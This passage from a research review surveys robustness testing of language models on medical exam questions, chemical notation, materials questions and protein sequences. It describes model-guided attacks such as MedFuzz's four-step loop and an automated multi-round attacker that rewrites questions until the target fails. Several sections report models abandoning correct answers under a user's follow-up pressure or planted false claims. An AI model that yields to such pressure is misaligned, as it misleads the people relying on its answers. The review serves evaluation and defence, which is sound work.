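These weaknesses have shrunk, at least on MedQA. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested four models from the first half of 2026 on 100 MedQA questions. In one version the options were in a different order, and in another, "None of the other answers is correct" replaced the right option. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Original | Options reordered | Correct option removed |
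|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 92 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 98 | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 95 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 96 | 94 |

Reordering the options made almost no difference, and in a repeat with 300 questions it changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Removing the correct option lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, compared with 9 to 38 for the models that Bedi and colleagues tested a year earlier.

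Part of that improvement may come from the prompt. Afrasyab told the models that one option might say the answer was not listed, and that they should choose it if appropriate. Even with this hint, the models chose a wrong option on 25% to 41% of 200 MedMCQA questions, so the problem is smaller on MedQA but still substantial on MedMCQA.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used difficult clinical cases published in the medical journal *JAMA* and replaced the correct diagnosis or treatment in the answer options with "None of the Above". GPT-5.2 chose that option only about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. Otherwise they picked one of the three wrong answers. GPT-5.2 chose the replacement option in only 25% of cases when it was "I don't know", and in 20% when it was "I need assistance". The model had the same evidence each time, so its choices depended on the reason given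 for not answering. Guo and colleagues also found that, within several model families, the ability to find the right answer improved faster with model size than the ability to notice that it was missing.

The phrase "None of these" does not seem to confuse models by itself. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that accuracy on general benchmarks usually rose slightly when the phrase replaced a wrong option, but fell when it replaced the correct one.

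It is easier to tell that a question lacks a correct answer than that it lacks the evidence needed to answer it. Afrasyab also removed the patient's description from MedQA questions and added an option saying that there was not enough information. The models still chose a specific answer 10% to 20% of the time. They did so 86% to 92% of the time on MedMCQA, but this doesn't mean they failed that much more often, because many of those questions are short and a model can answer them from the last sentence alone.

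### Irrelevant details

Exam questions contain few details that have no purpose, whereas real patients often mention things that don't matter. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, had GPT-4o write one irrelevant sentence for each MedQA question, based on a medical term from a wrong option. They made two versions:

- **Non-medical use of the term:** "The patient enjoys stargazing, and his favourite constellation is Lupus."
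- **Someone else's illness:** "The patient's neighbour has a dog with lupus."

Either sentence could go into the description of the man with chlamydia without affecting the diagnosis.

In one question, paramedics bring in a confused man who smells of alcohol. In the added sentence, a friend of the man's aunt carries sweets because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o chose low blood sugar as the cause of the man's symptoms and cited the sweets as evidence. In another question, a boy with red urine jokes that the plot of a novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the joke a "hint" and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA. Models may have learned from exam questions to treat every detail as relevant.

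Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 17.8 points when the questions included the non-medical terms and by 1.3 to 17.9 points when they mentioned other people's illnesses. The commercial models lost just under 4 points on average, while the general open models lost almost 11. Models that did better on the original questions tended to lose less accuracy, and the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the most robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

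Text that looks useful can also distract models. Vishwanath and colleagues added passages from a standard internal medicine textbook to the questions, as a system that looks up references might do. The effect ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9 points. A passage's similarity to the question did not reliably predict whether it would help.

Strong models show this weakness less than weak ones, which suggests that it shrinks as models improve. It may persist on harder material, since red herrings still lowered average scores on graduate economics problems in 2026.

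### Patient characteristics chosen by another model

Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024), in *MedFuzz*, used one language model to find details that would mislead another. The name comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it unexpected input. Their method is a model-guided attack with four steps:

1. The attacker, GPT-4, sees a MedQA question and its correct answer. It adds details such as the patient's income, origin or habits, with instructions not to change the correct answer.
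2. The target model answers the altered question without seeing the original or any earlier attempt.
3. If the target answers correctly, the attacker reads its reasoning and its confidence in each option, then plans a different change.
4. The attack ends when the target gives a wrong answer or after five attempts.

For the man with chlamydia, the attacker might add that he is a poor immigrant living in crowded housing. This stereotype is meant to draw the target towards tuberculosis, while the man's symptoms and recent exposure still point to chlamydia.

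In one example, a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease has elongated, curved cells on his blood smear, and GPT-3.5 initially diagnosed him correctly. GPT-4 then added to the question that the family was poor, that his parents used herbal remedies and came from a region where another blood condition, haemoglobin C, was common, and that a sibling had a related disorder. GPT-3.5 changed its diagnosis to haemoglobin C. Some of these details are real evidence about inherited disease, so the example is not a pure test of stereotyping.

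A target might also change its answer because it was unsure to begin with, or because any extra text of that length would have disturbed it. Ness and colleagues check for this with a permutation test. GPT-4 rewrites the added text with the same sentence structure and number of words but harmless content. For instance, the parents become researchers in a region where malaria is common. Let p₀ be the target's probability of answering the original question correctly, pₐ its probability after the attack and pᵢ its probability with harmless version i. For M harmless versions, the significance level is:

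p-value = (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[|pᵢ − p₀| ≥ |pₐ − p₀|]

Suppose the attack lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, a change of 0.6. If three of 30 harmless versions change it by at least as much, the p-value is 0.1.

In the sickle cell case, none of the 30 harmless versions had as large an effect as the attack, giving a p-value below 1/30. The other cases tested had p-values from 0.1 to 0.63, even though doctors had picked them as interesting examples. Many attacks may therefore succeed more because the model's answer is unstable than because of the details the attacker chose.

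GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about as well as the average human test-taker (76.6%) after up to five attempts to alter each question to mislead them. Each further attempt lowered scores by less than the one before. The models' explanations were a poor guide to why their answers changed. In 10% to 20% of successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the explanation mentioned none of the added details, and in most it left out at least one.

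In a later test, *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) used fixed additions instead of a search, putting a short description of a patient's race and sex before each of 150 MedQA questions. Across six models, many of them small, 20.3% of answers differed from those given without the description. MedGemma 27B's answers changed least often, at 16.0%.

A fifth of the answers changed, but race or sex may not have caused all of those changes. If a question did not open with an age, the added sentence made the patient 45 years old, so a case about a newborn could begin by describing a 45-year-old. Some answers may also have changed between runs without any added sentence. A harmless sentence of similar length, like those in the MedFuzz permutation test, would have helped to separate these effects.

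### False claims and everyday wording

People who ask a chatbot about their health often use everyday language, and some repeat false claims. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, tested how four small models handle both. To test everyday language, they replaced medical terms with common ones, so that "dysuria" might become "pain when peeing". To test misinformation, they put a false health claim before the question and labelled it as unsupported.

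Across 100 questions from each of three datasets, false claims lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 points and everyday wording by 1.4. The difference was much smaller on MedQA, one of the three. There, the averages work out at 3.5 points for false claims and 2.3 for everyday wording:

| Model | Original MedQA accuracy (%) | With a false claim (%) | With everyday wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 59 | 56 |
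| Mistral-7B | 50 | 39 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63 | 65 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 72 | 68 | 73 |

Mistral-7B accounts for most of the MedQA loss from false claims. The larger overall figure is due in large part to a third dataset, in which models judge whether a tweet supports COVID-19 vaccination. Accuracy on that dataset fell by 3 to 19 points. Zhao and Yang took their claims from collections of health misinformation, much of it about COVID-19, and matched them to questions by shared words. A false claim about vaccines may strongly affect the answer to a question about vaccines but have little effect on the answer to one about a man with painful urination.

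False claims do far more damage when they are tailored to a particular question. For *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write a misleading sentence supporting each wrong option. For the man with chlamydia, one might be "Under current guidelines, white blood cells with a negative culture confirm tuberculosis." The sentence is false, and the correct answer is still chlamydia.

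With one such sentence in the prompt, average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. On the MedQA questions, the models gave wrong answers to 46.4% of those they had originally answered correctly. In most of the errors across the benchmark, the models chose the wrong option that the sentence supported, so they had followed the claim rather than erring at random.

The tests included strong models from early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest original accuracy, 83.5%, but fell to 29.9%. GPT-5.4 started at 81.3% and lost 36.1% of its correct answers. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly but made both Gemini models more likely to accept a false claim. This weakness has lasted longer than the problem with reordered options.

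The effect of a false sentence depended heavily on its apparent source. Models switched away from 69.5% of their correct answers when the sentence appeared to come from a guideline or clinical document, 65.2% when it was a plain statement, and only 18.5% when it appeared as the patient's own belief. Made-up rules, thresholds and exceptions were especially effective, perhaps because models have little basis for rejecting a specific rule that sounds official.

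A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the altered questions and judged that the original answer was still correct for 84.3% of them. Faulty questions could therefore explain part of the loss, but not most of it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the models with a true sentence about the correct option added to the misleading sentences about all the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions, but this average hid changes in individual answers. The models still lost 18.7% of their originally correct answers and made up for it by using the true sentence to get other questions right.

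A warning that the added context might be false reduced the loss of correct answers by only 10 to 14 percentage points in three models. Web search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro much more, cutting its loss from 81.5% to 16.1% of correct answers on a set of very hard academic questions. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% with search, so access to good sources does not help much if a model cannot identify which sources are reliable.

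### Pressure after the first answer

A user can also wait for an answer and then question it. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, tested this with MedQA-Followup, a set of follow-up messages for all 1,273 MedQA questions. After the model answers the question about the man with chlamydia, the user might reply in one of these ways:

- **Neutral request:** "Please double-check your reasoning."
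- **Wrong suggestion:** "A senior clinician believes the answer is tuberculosis."
- **Misleading context:** "Tuberculosis of the urinary tract can cause painful urination and white blood cells in urine that grows nothing on an ordinary culture."

Everything in the last message is true. GPT-4.1 wrote the real versions to support the second most likely option without contradicting the correct one. Some versions presented the text as clinical evidence and others as material retrieved from a medical reference. The model being tested has to determine that these facts do not outweigh the evidence for its first answer.

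The table gives accuracy in percent. The rows for suggestions and neutral requests are averages over several wordings.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 91.2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 84.7 | 64.2 |
| Wrong suggestion in the first prompt | 89.3 | 92.1 | 89.6 | 78.8 | 53.1 |
| Neutral request after the answer | 84.6 | 92.0 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 64.1 |
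| Wrong suggestion after the answer | 48.6 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Misleading context after the answer | 29.9 | 49.0 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 20.7 |
| The same, as retrieved reference text | 13.5 | 47.8 | 32.5 | 27.6 | 24.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 13.5% when the misleading context looked like reference material. That is well below chance, so the text was steering it towards a particular wrong answer. Claude was also the only model that often changed its answers without any new information. When the user asked it to identify and remove unsupported assumptions, its accuracy fell to 69.6%, while GPT-4.1's fell by less than a point. Manczak and colleagues ran Claude without its extended reasoning mode, which may have made it easier to sway.

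They conclude that models resist misleading input in a first prompt but not in a follow-up. But these results allow a direct comparison only for wrong suggestions, because the misleading context always came after an answer. The timing of suggestions made a very large difference for Claude, a moderate one for MedGemma 27B and little for the others. GPT-4.1 lost only 3 points when a wrong suggestion followed its answer, but more than 43 when misleading context did.

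The content of the message therefore seems to matter at least as much as its timing. Zhou and colleagues' results support this, since one well-chosen false sentence was enough to mislead newer models before they had answered. In both studies, most models resisted an opinion more easily than something that looked like medical evidence. The models in MedQA-Followup all date from 2025, and it is not yet known whether their successors hold up better in a longer conversation.

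Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, automated the whole process. They first told 16 models that more than one option could be correct, which lowered the median MedQA score from 86% to 80%. Then they took 100 questions that each model had still answered correctly and let an attacking program alter them over as many as five rounds. The program could choose from six kinds of change:

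- negating an answer
- reversing the question
- adding wrong options
- adding a distracting story
- adding a cue meant to trigger a cognitive bias
- adding a physiologically impossible detail

After each round, the program combined changes, made them stronger or tried something else, based on the conversation so far. In the chlamydia question, it might first add a story about the man's trip and then change "most likely cause" to "least likely cause".

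The models eventually failed on 94% of the questions. Even o4-mini, the most robust model, failed on 69%. Reversing the question was the most effective change. It changes the correct answer, so a model that keeps the original answer shows signs of overstability.

As with other model-guided attacks, the failure rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the five rounds were independent, a 43% chance of failing each one would give an overall failure rate of 94% (1 − 0.57⁵), and a 21% chance would give o4-mini's 69%. The rounds were not independent, however, because the program learned from each reply. Most models failed within three rounds.

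Pan and colleagues found similar failures outside multiple-choice exams. They used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which doctors had specified what a good answer should include or avoid. The program found a requirement that a model had met, then tried to make the model violate it, for example by prescribing antibiotics when it should not. Using only the distracting stories, bias cues and impossible details, the program succeeded in 76% of attempts on average against the six best models.

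## Rewritten molecules, materials questions and protein sequences

Researchers who alter a medical question often need a clinician to confirm that the correct answer hasn't changed. In chemistry, software can rewrite a molecule and guarantee that the answer stays the same, because the standard notation allows many equally valid ways of writing one molecule. With proteins, even an expert may not know what a small change to a sequence does.

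### One molecule, many strings

SMILES notation describes a molecule in a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign for a double bond, parentheses for a branch, and a pair of matching digits for the two atoms that close a ring. Chemists usually leave out single bonds and hydrogen atoms.

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbons and an oxygen in a row, so it can be written as CCO or OCC, depending on which end comes first. *IMG2SMI* (2021) gives C(O)C as another valid form. Switching between these forms preserves the meaning, so a model that can read the notation should predict the same solubility or toxicity for all three. Changing CCO to COC keeps the same letters but changes the meaning. With the oxygen in the middle, the molecule is dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature.

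Molecules with rings allow more kinds of rewriting. Here are four ways to write nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3:

- Canonical: NC(=O)c1cccnc1
- Kekulé: NC(=O)C1=CC=CN=C1
- Random atom order: c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O
- New ring number: NC(=O)c8cccnc8

A canonical string is the one a program selects by fixed rules. Its lowercase letters mark an aromatic ring, whose atoms share electrons around the whole ring. The Kekulé form shows the same ring with alternating single and double bonds. A fifth kind of rewrite spells out every hydrogen atom.

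### Chemical language models

Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations*, applied these five rewritings to 12 models with between 6 million and 770 million parameters. They first computed an embedding for each original string in a set of about 3,300 molecules. They then checked whether the closest embedding among all the rewritten strings belonged to the same molecule. The table shows how often it did, in percent:

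| Model | New ring numbers | Kekulé | Canonical | Random atom order | Added hydrogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text+Chem T5 (augmented version) | 97.2 | 77.1 | 60.6 | 51.2 | 5.6 |
| nach0 | 92.4 | 72.0 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 2.7 |
| PubChemDeBERTa | 96.4 | 53.6 | 32.8 | 22.3 | 2.2 |
| ChemBERTa | 92.6 | 44.2 | 26.6 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| SciFive | 98.5 | 48.2 | 29.7 | 22.6 | 2.6 |

SciFive had the best result for new ring numbers, although its developers trained it on ordinary and biomedical text, not SMILES. A high score on this test can therefore come from matching similar-looking strings. The results also get worse as more of the text changes. New ring numbers require edits equal to about 4% of the string's length, counted in fragments, compared with 65% for random atom order and 223% for added hydrogens.

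Task results are better evidence, because a model might represent two strings differently and still give the same answer. Ganeeva and colleagues trained models on ordinary strings and tested them on rewritten ones. Adding hydrogens to the strings raised the typical error in predicted solubility from 0.87 to 7.93. Each unit is a factor of ten, so the predictions became useless. PubChemDeBERTa's accuracy at identifying molecules that block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease fell from 80% to 38%. Changing the ring numbers had much less effect. For one version of Text+Chem T5, it raised the solubility error only from 0.93 to 0.99.

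The models also wrote descriptions of molecules, which the researchers compared with reference descriptions using METEOR, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. MolT5-large scored 0.603 with new ring numbers, 0.546 with Kekulé strings and 0.317 with added hydrogens.

Databases normally omit hydrogens, so the models' training data rarely included strings with hydrogens written out. The large drops in performance on these strings show that the models had learned one style of notation. Failures on Kekulé and canonical strings matter more in practice because both are common, whereas most users would never type out the hydrogens.

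### Notation that gives away the answer

Benchmarks already mix these styles. In *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation*, Kikuchi, Yoshikai and colleagues (2025) compared the strings in six standard benchmarks with those that RDKit, a widely used program, produces for the same molecules. The strings differed in 58.7% of cases.

In ClinTox, a benchmark on drug toxicity in clinical trials, the notation used for a molecule correlated with its label. All 96 molecules whose aromatic rings were written in Kekulé form were labelled toxic, and they made up 86% of the toxic molecules. A model could therefore score well by recognising the notation alone.

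Kikuchi and colleagues measured how well this would work using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic drug gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the test portion, 17 toxic drugs had Kekulé strings, out of what the published figures imply were 22. A rule that flags Kekulé strings and knows nothing else would get:

AUROC = 17/22 + ½ × 5/22 = 0.886

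Rewriting only those 17 strings in aromatic form lowered the AUROC of the researchers' own model from 0.967 to 0.663. The same kind of change lowered AUROC from 0.960 to 0.873 on a benchmark about which drugs can enter the brain.

MoLFormer, a large chemical language model, had a similar problem. A classifier built on it had an AUROC of 0.999 on the original ClinTox strings, but 0.694 when every molecule was written in Kekulé form and 0.601 in aromatic form. Training the classifier equally on both forms made its predictions much more consistent but lowered its AUROC on the original strings to 0.811. A developer who looked only at the original test set would therefore have chosen the less reliable version.

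### General models and chemical notation

Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, tested 38 openly available language models, 11 of them specialised in chemistry. The models counted features of molecules, such as rings, or listed the atoms that formed them. Software calculated the correct answers from the structures, so the answer key did not depend on human judgement. Accuracy, in percent, was:

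| Model | Counting, canonical | Counting, Kekulé | Counting, random order | Locating, canonical | Locating, Kekulé | Locating, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.5 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 36.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.0 | 36.5 | 39.2 | 38.5 | 25.6 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 18.9 | 33.8 |
| ChemDFM-R-14B (specialised) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

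Kekulé strings lowered accuracy more than random atom order, especially when models had to locate atoms. DeepSeek-R1 lost 15.7 points on that task, a relative drop of 45%. Bartmann and colleagues write that accuracy fell for all ten best models under every rewriting, but their figures show that several of these models scored slightly higher on counting when the atom order was random.

The size of the Kekulé effect is uncertain because the researchers chose each molecule's notation at random, so the columns cover different molecules. Only molecules with aromatic rings can have a separate Kekulé form, and these may be harder on average.

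The ring-number test compared the same questions before and after rewriting. GPT-OSS-20B's counting score fell from 36.1% to 19.5%, while Qwen3-235B's barely changed, from 33.6% to 33.0%. Of the rewritings Ganeeva and colleagues tested, this kind did the least harm to their small chemical models, but it nearly halved the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger general model. Bartmann and colleagues used ring numbers up to 100, and such numbers may have been rare in some models' training data.

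The specialised models were too inaccurate for changes in their scores to mean much. The best of them, ChemDFM-R-14B, was 8.7% accurate across the whole benchmark, compared with 47.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Eight of ten chemistry models did worse than the general models they were built from, partly because they more often gave answers in the wrong format.

Reasoning models have also performed better with familiar notation. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o3-mini could match the atoms in two strings for the same molecule. It was 69% accurate when the strings started from a random atom but then followed the canonical rules, and 52% when the whole order was random. In another task, the model had to find the shortest path between two marked atoms. The canonical string always began at one of them, so a model could often estimate the distance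 from the other's position in the text. Better scores on canonical strings can come from this kind of clue as well as from memorised patterns.

Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in Molecular Representations*, tested whether models make the same prediction when a molecule is written as a SMILES string, such as CCO, and as a systematic chemical name, such as "ethanol". General models did so at most 1% of the time. If each question has one right answer, they were therefore right on both forms at most 1% of the time, so the result is evidence of poor chemical ability as much as of fragility.

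Researchers have begun to test meaning-changing edits too. *Do LLMs Truly Generalize in the Molecular Domain?* (2026) reports that a single controlled edit to a molecule's structure can substantially reduce performance. Such an edit produces a new molecule, which may be harder, so the drop needs more careful interpretation than one caused by rewriting the same molecule from CCO to OCC.

### Materials science

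Altered questions about materials look more like the medical ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A*, used 113 multiple-choice questions from a first-year university course. They changed the questions in five ways:

- converting some quantities to other units, such as 0.1 nanometres to 1 angstrom
- reordering the sentences
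- replacing technical terms with synonyms
- adding irrelevant information from outside materials science
- adding unnecessary materials-science information that contained numbers

GPT-4o's accuracy stayed above 80% on the easy questions with every change except mixed units. On medium and hard questions, mixed units, reordered sentences and unnecessary numbers lowered its accuracy the most, while irrelevant information from outside the field slightly raised it. The older GPT-3.5 was most affected by unnecessary numbers, and its accuracy on the hard questions was close to guessing before any changes.

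With only 34 hard questions, one answer changes the score by almost 3 points, so small differences are unreliable. Mixed units also add a calculation, which would make the question harder for a student even though the correct answer stays the same. Part of the drop in score may therefore reflect arithmetic errors.

Wang and colleagues also tested LLM-Prop, a specialised model that predicts a material's band gap from a written description of its crystal structure. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, measured in electronvolts (eV). The average errors were:

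| Description | Average error (eV) | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.286 | – |
| Irrelevant information added | 0.287 | less than 1% |
| Sentences in random order | 0.323 | 13% |
| One sentence from another material's description added | 0.398 | 39% |

Shuffling the sentences gives the clearest evidence of a weakness, because the description still contains the same facts. LLM-Prop was trained on descriptions that followed a fixed template, and it apparently relied on the sentence order. A sentence about another crystal gives weaker evidence, because it makes the description contradict itself and no reader could be sure which part to ignore.

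The choice of examples shown to a model can greatly affect its answers to the same question. In one test, general models predicted the strength of steels after seeing up to 25 examples. When the examples were unlike the steel in question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often repeated the same few values regardless of composition. With the 25 most similar steels as examples, its average error was 80.5 megapascals, close to that of the best conventional machine-learning model.

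### Mutations and protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string using an alphabet of 20 letters. Protein language models learn by predicting hidden letters in these strings, much as BERT predicts hidden words. Researchers use these models to predict a protein's shape, its function or the effect of a mutation.

Replacing one letter in a protein sequence resembles a typo but has no predictable effect on the protein's function. A single substitution in haemoglobin causes sickle cell disease, while many others do no noticeable harm. *RegimeFormer* (2026) describes how whole proteins differ in their tolerance of mutations. Laboratory experiments can measure the effect of a substitution, but they cover only a small part of the possible changes. Researchers often fill the gap with predictions from protein language models, but these predictions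 are not an independent answer key for testing the same models.

Niloy, Aydin and Moazzam (2026), in *Probing Adversarial Robustness of Protein Language Models*, made random substitutions in eight short proteins and gave them to the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta. They measured perplexity, which is higher when the model finds a sequence less likely. For a protein with n amino acids:

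Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | all the other amino acids))

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the actual amino acid aᵢ when its position is hidden. Perplexity rose by an average of 9.9% when the target was to change 1% of the amino acids, 11.9% at 5% and 23.5% at 10%. However, every protein had at least one substitution and the longest had only 76 amino acids, so the 1% setting always changed more than 1% of the sequence. For five of the eight proteins, the 1% and 5% settings both changed a single amino acid.

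A rise in perplexity after mutation can be correct, because random mutations often damage proteins and a good model should assign lower probability to many of the altered sequences. A model that assigned equal probability to all 20 amino acids would have a perplexity of 20, and ESM-2's was 21.2 on an unaltered fragment of lysozyme. Mutations raised its perplexity on that fragment by at most 0.9%. Niloy and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but more likely the model had learned too little about the fragment for mutations to make a difference. The largest rise, 66.6%, was for the protein that the model had predicted best before mutation.

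Larger versions of ESM-2 are not clearly more stable. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that substitutions in 1% to 10% of a sequence disturbed the model's internal representations more as its size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The 15-billion-parameter version seemed more stable than the 3-billion one, but further tests suggested that this result was misleading. These measurements have the same problem as perplexity, because a harmful mutation should change how a model represents a protein.

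*Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) describes a different test, which replaces amino-acid letters consistently, as in a simple cipher. ESM-2 then predicts which parts of the protein touch when it folds. With random replacements, its predictions barely overlapped with the original ones (0.042 for the smallest version and 0.035 for the 3-billion-parameter version). When the replacements had similar chemical properties, the overlap was much greater and increased with model size.

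On the small protein ubiquitin, a medium-sized ESM-2 had a precision of 0.737, more than twice that of an older statistical method. After the amino acid letters were randomly relabelled, ESM-2 did worse than the older method. But each letter stands for a particular amino acid, so the relabelled string describes a different protein, which might not fold the same way. The result shows that ESM-2 depends on the identities of the amino acids, as a chemist would.

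Real errors are easier to identify when the effects of mutations are known. *Biosecurity-Aware AI* (2025) reports a model-guided attack on ESM models that classify genetic variants. The attack adds trained numerical inputs, called soft prompts, that do not correspond to any amino acids. It reduced the AUROC of a 150-million-parameter ESM-2 by 0.07 on one set of variants and 0.10 on another. This shows that someone with access to a model's internals can disrupt it, but not how often natural sequences would do so.

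### Eleven biological models

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Duan and Zhang presented the broadest of these biological studies, *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*. Their team ran 2,128 experiments on 11 models, only some of which are language models:

| Type | Models |
|---|---|
| Protein language models | ESM-1, ESM-3, SaProt |
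| Models that combine language-model methods with protein structure | ESM-GearNet, S3F, ESM-IF1 |
| Networks that work from protein structure | GearNet, ProNet, ProteinMPNN |
| Models that reconstruct 3D shapes from microscope images | CryoDRGN, CryoNeRF |

The alterations imitated common faults in laboratory data, such as slightly misplaced atoms, missing amino acids and wrong labels. Severe errors in atom positions made both ESM-3 and ProNet fail, but mislabelled amino acids affected only ESM-3, because ProNet relies mainly on the protein's shape.

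GearNet, which represents a protein as a graph of points and links, was especially sensitive to small changes in how software draws the links. In the worst cases, a 1% difference in the graph lowered its score for predicting protein function from about 0.7 to 0.1.

Duan and Zhang also compared GearNet with BLAST, an older program that searches for similar sequences. GearNet lost 6% to 15% of its accuracy, while BLAST's results hardly changed. BLAST had an advantage in this comparison because it does not use atom positions, so errors in them cannot affect it.

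CryoDRGN, which combines many noisy images of a molecule into one 3D shape, was much more robust. The finest detail it could resolve stayed at 3.5 angstroms at every reported strength of a gradient-based attack on the images. Resolution worsened to 8.6 angstroms with heavy blurring and to 64.7 when the images were shifted far off centre. Duan and Zhang suggest that errors in individual images average out. A language model that reads a single protein sequence has no comparable set of repeated measurements to average.

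### How testing compares with biomedicine

Chemistry has the most precise meaning-preserving tests of any field covered here, but developers do not always report enough detail for the tests to be used. Kikuchi and colleagues reviewed 174 studies. For 71 of them, they could not determine from the article or its supplement how researchers had prepared the SMILES strings, and code repositories resolved only 10 of these cases.

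Researchers have done much less testing in materials science. Wang and colleagues tested two general models, now outdated, on their altered exam and one specialised model on their altered descriptions. Protein researchers have tested more models, but often without a reliable way to tell an error from a correct response to a mutation. Biomedical researchers have had longer to develop their methods, and several of their test sets include checks by clinicians.

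Adversarial testing is at a similarly early stage in other sciences. In *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that small, structured changes could destabilise AI predictions in five fields, including climate modelling, quantum chemistry and fluid dynamics. Many of the systems in these fields process physical measurements or simulations instead of text, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

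The tests outside medicine also don't cover the newest general models. Researchers have tried altered medical questions on models from the first half of 2026, but the general models in MolecularIQ all date from 2025 or earlier. Its results may therefore understate how well the leading models of late 2026 read rewritten molecules.

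## When a lower score shows a real weakness

A lower score on a perturbed test set shows that a model is not robust only when a harmless change made the model answer incorrectly. The score can also fall because the altered items have the wrong answer key, because the new version is a harder task, or because of how researchers picked and counted the questions.

### Altered items with the wrong answer key

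Most tests that use synonyms or typos score the altered item against the original answer. If the edit has changed the right answer, a model that reads the new text correctly is marked wrong. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TextFooler, the synonym attack. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then changed its label from positive to negative, as many people would.

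Morris and colleagues asked people whether such changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. Both are well below 4, the rating for "agree".

Jin and colleagues, who built TextFooler, had reported much better results. Their raters scored each altered text as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), averaging 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for natural language inference. The wording of the question may explain the difference. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

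A more direct check is whether people still give the original answer. In *AdvExpander* (2020), crowd workers judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Their accuracy fell to 71.5% on pairs altered by TextFooler, mostly because it had substituted poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until raters agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. Across five test sets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Some of the lost successes were valid, because strict limits also reject some good synonyms. Still, the rules affected the success rate far more than the search did. A more thorough search that used more than 40 times as many queries raised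 success on film reviews only from 91.1% to 95.0% under the loose rules and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimate that 96% to 99% of the examples from four word-replacement attacks do not preserve the original text's meaning. They combined human ratings of individual replacements with a probability calculation. The more words an attack changes, the more likely it is that at least one replacement is bad. If 60% of replacements were acceptable, only 8% of examples with five independent replacements would be free of bad ones (0.6⁵). Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the research on attacks suggests.

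### The 90% figure from AdvGLUE

The best-known figure on faulty items comes from AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues write that around 90% of automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people as well. Their own breakdown does not support so strong a claim. For the five attacks on individual words, averaged over the five tasks, the generated examples ended up as follows:

| Outcome | Share of examples (%) |
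|---|---|
| Removed automatically: did not fool all three surrogate models | 54.6 |
| Removed automatically: more than 15% of the words changed | 25.9 |
| Removed by people: fewer than four of five annotators agreed | 7.7 |
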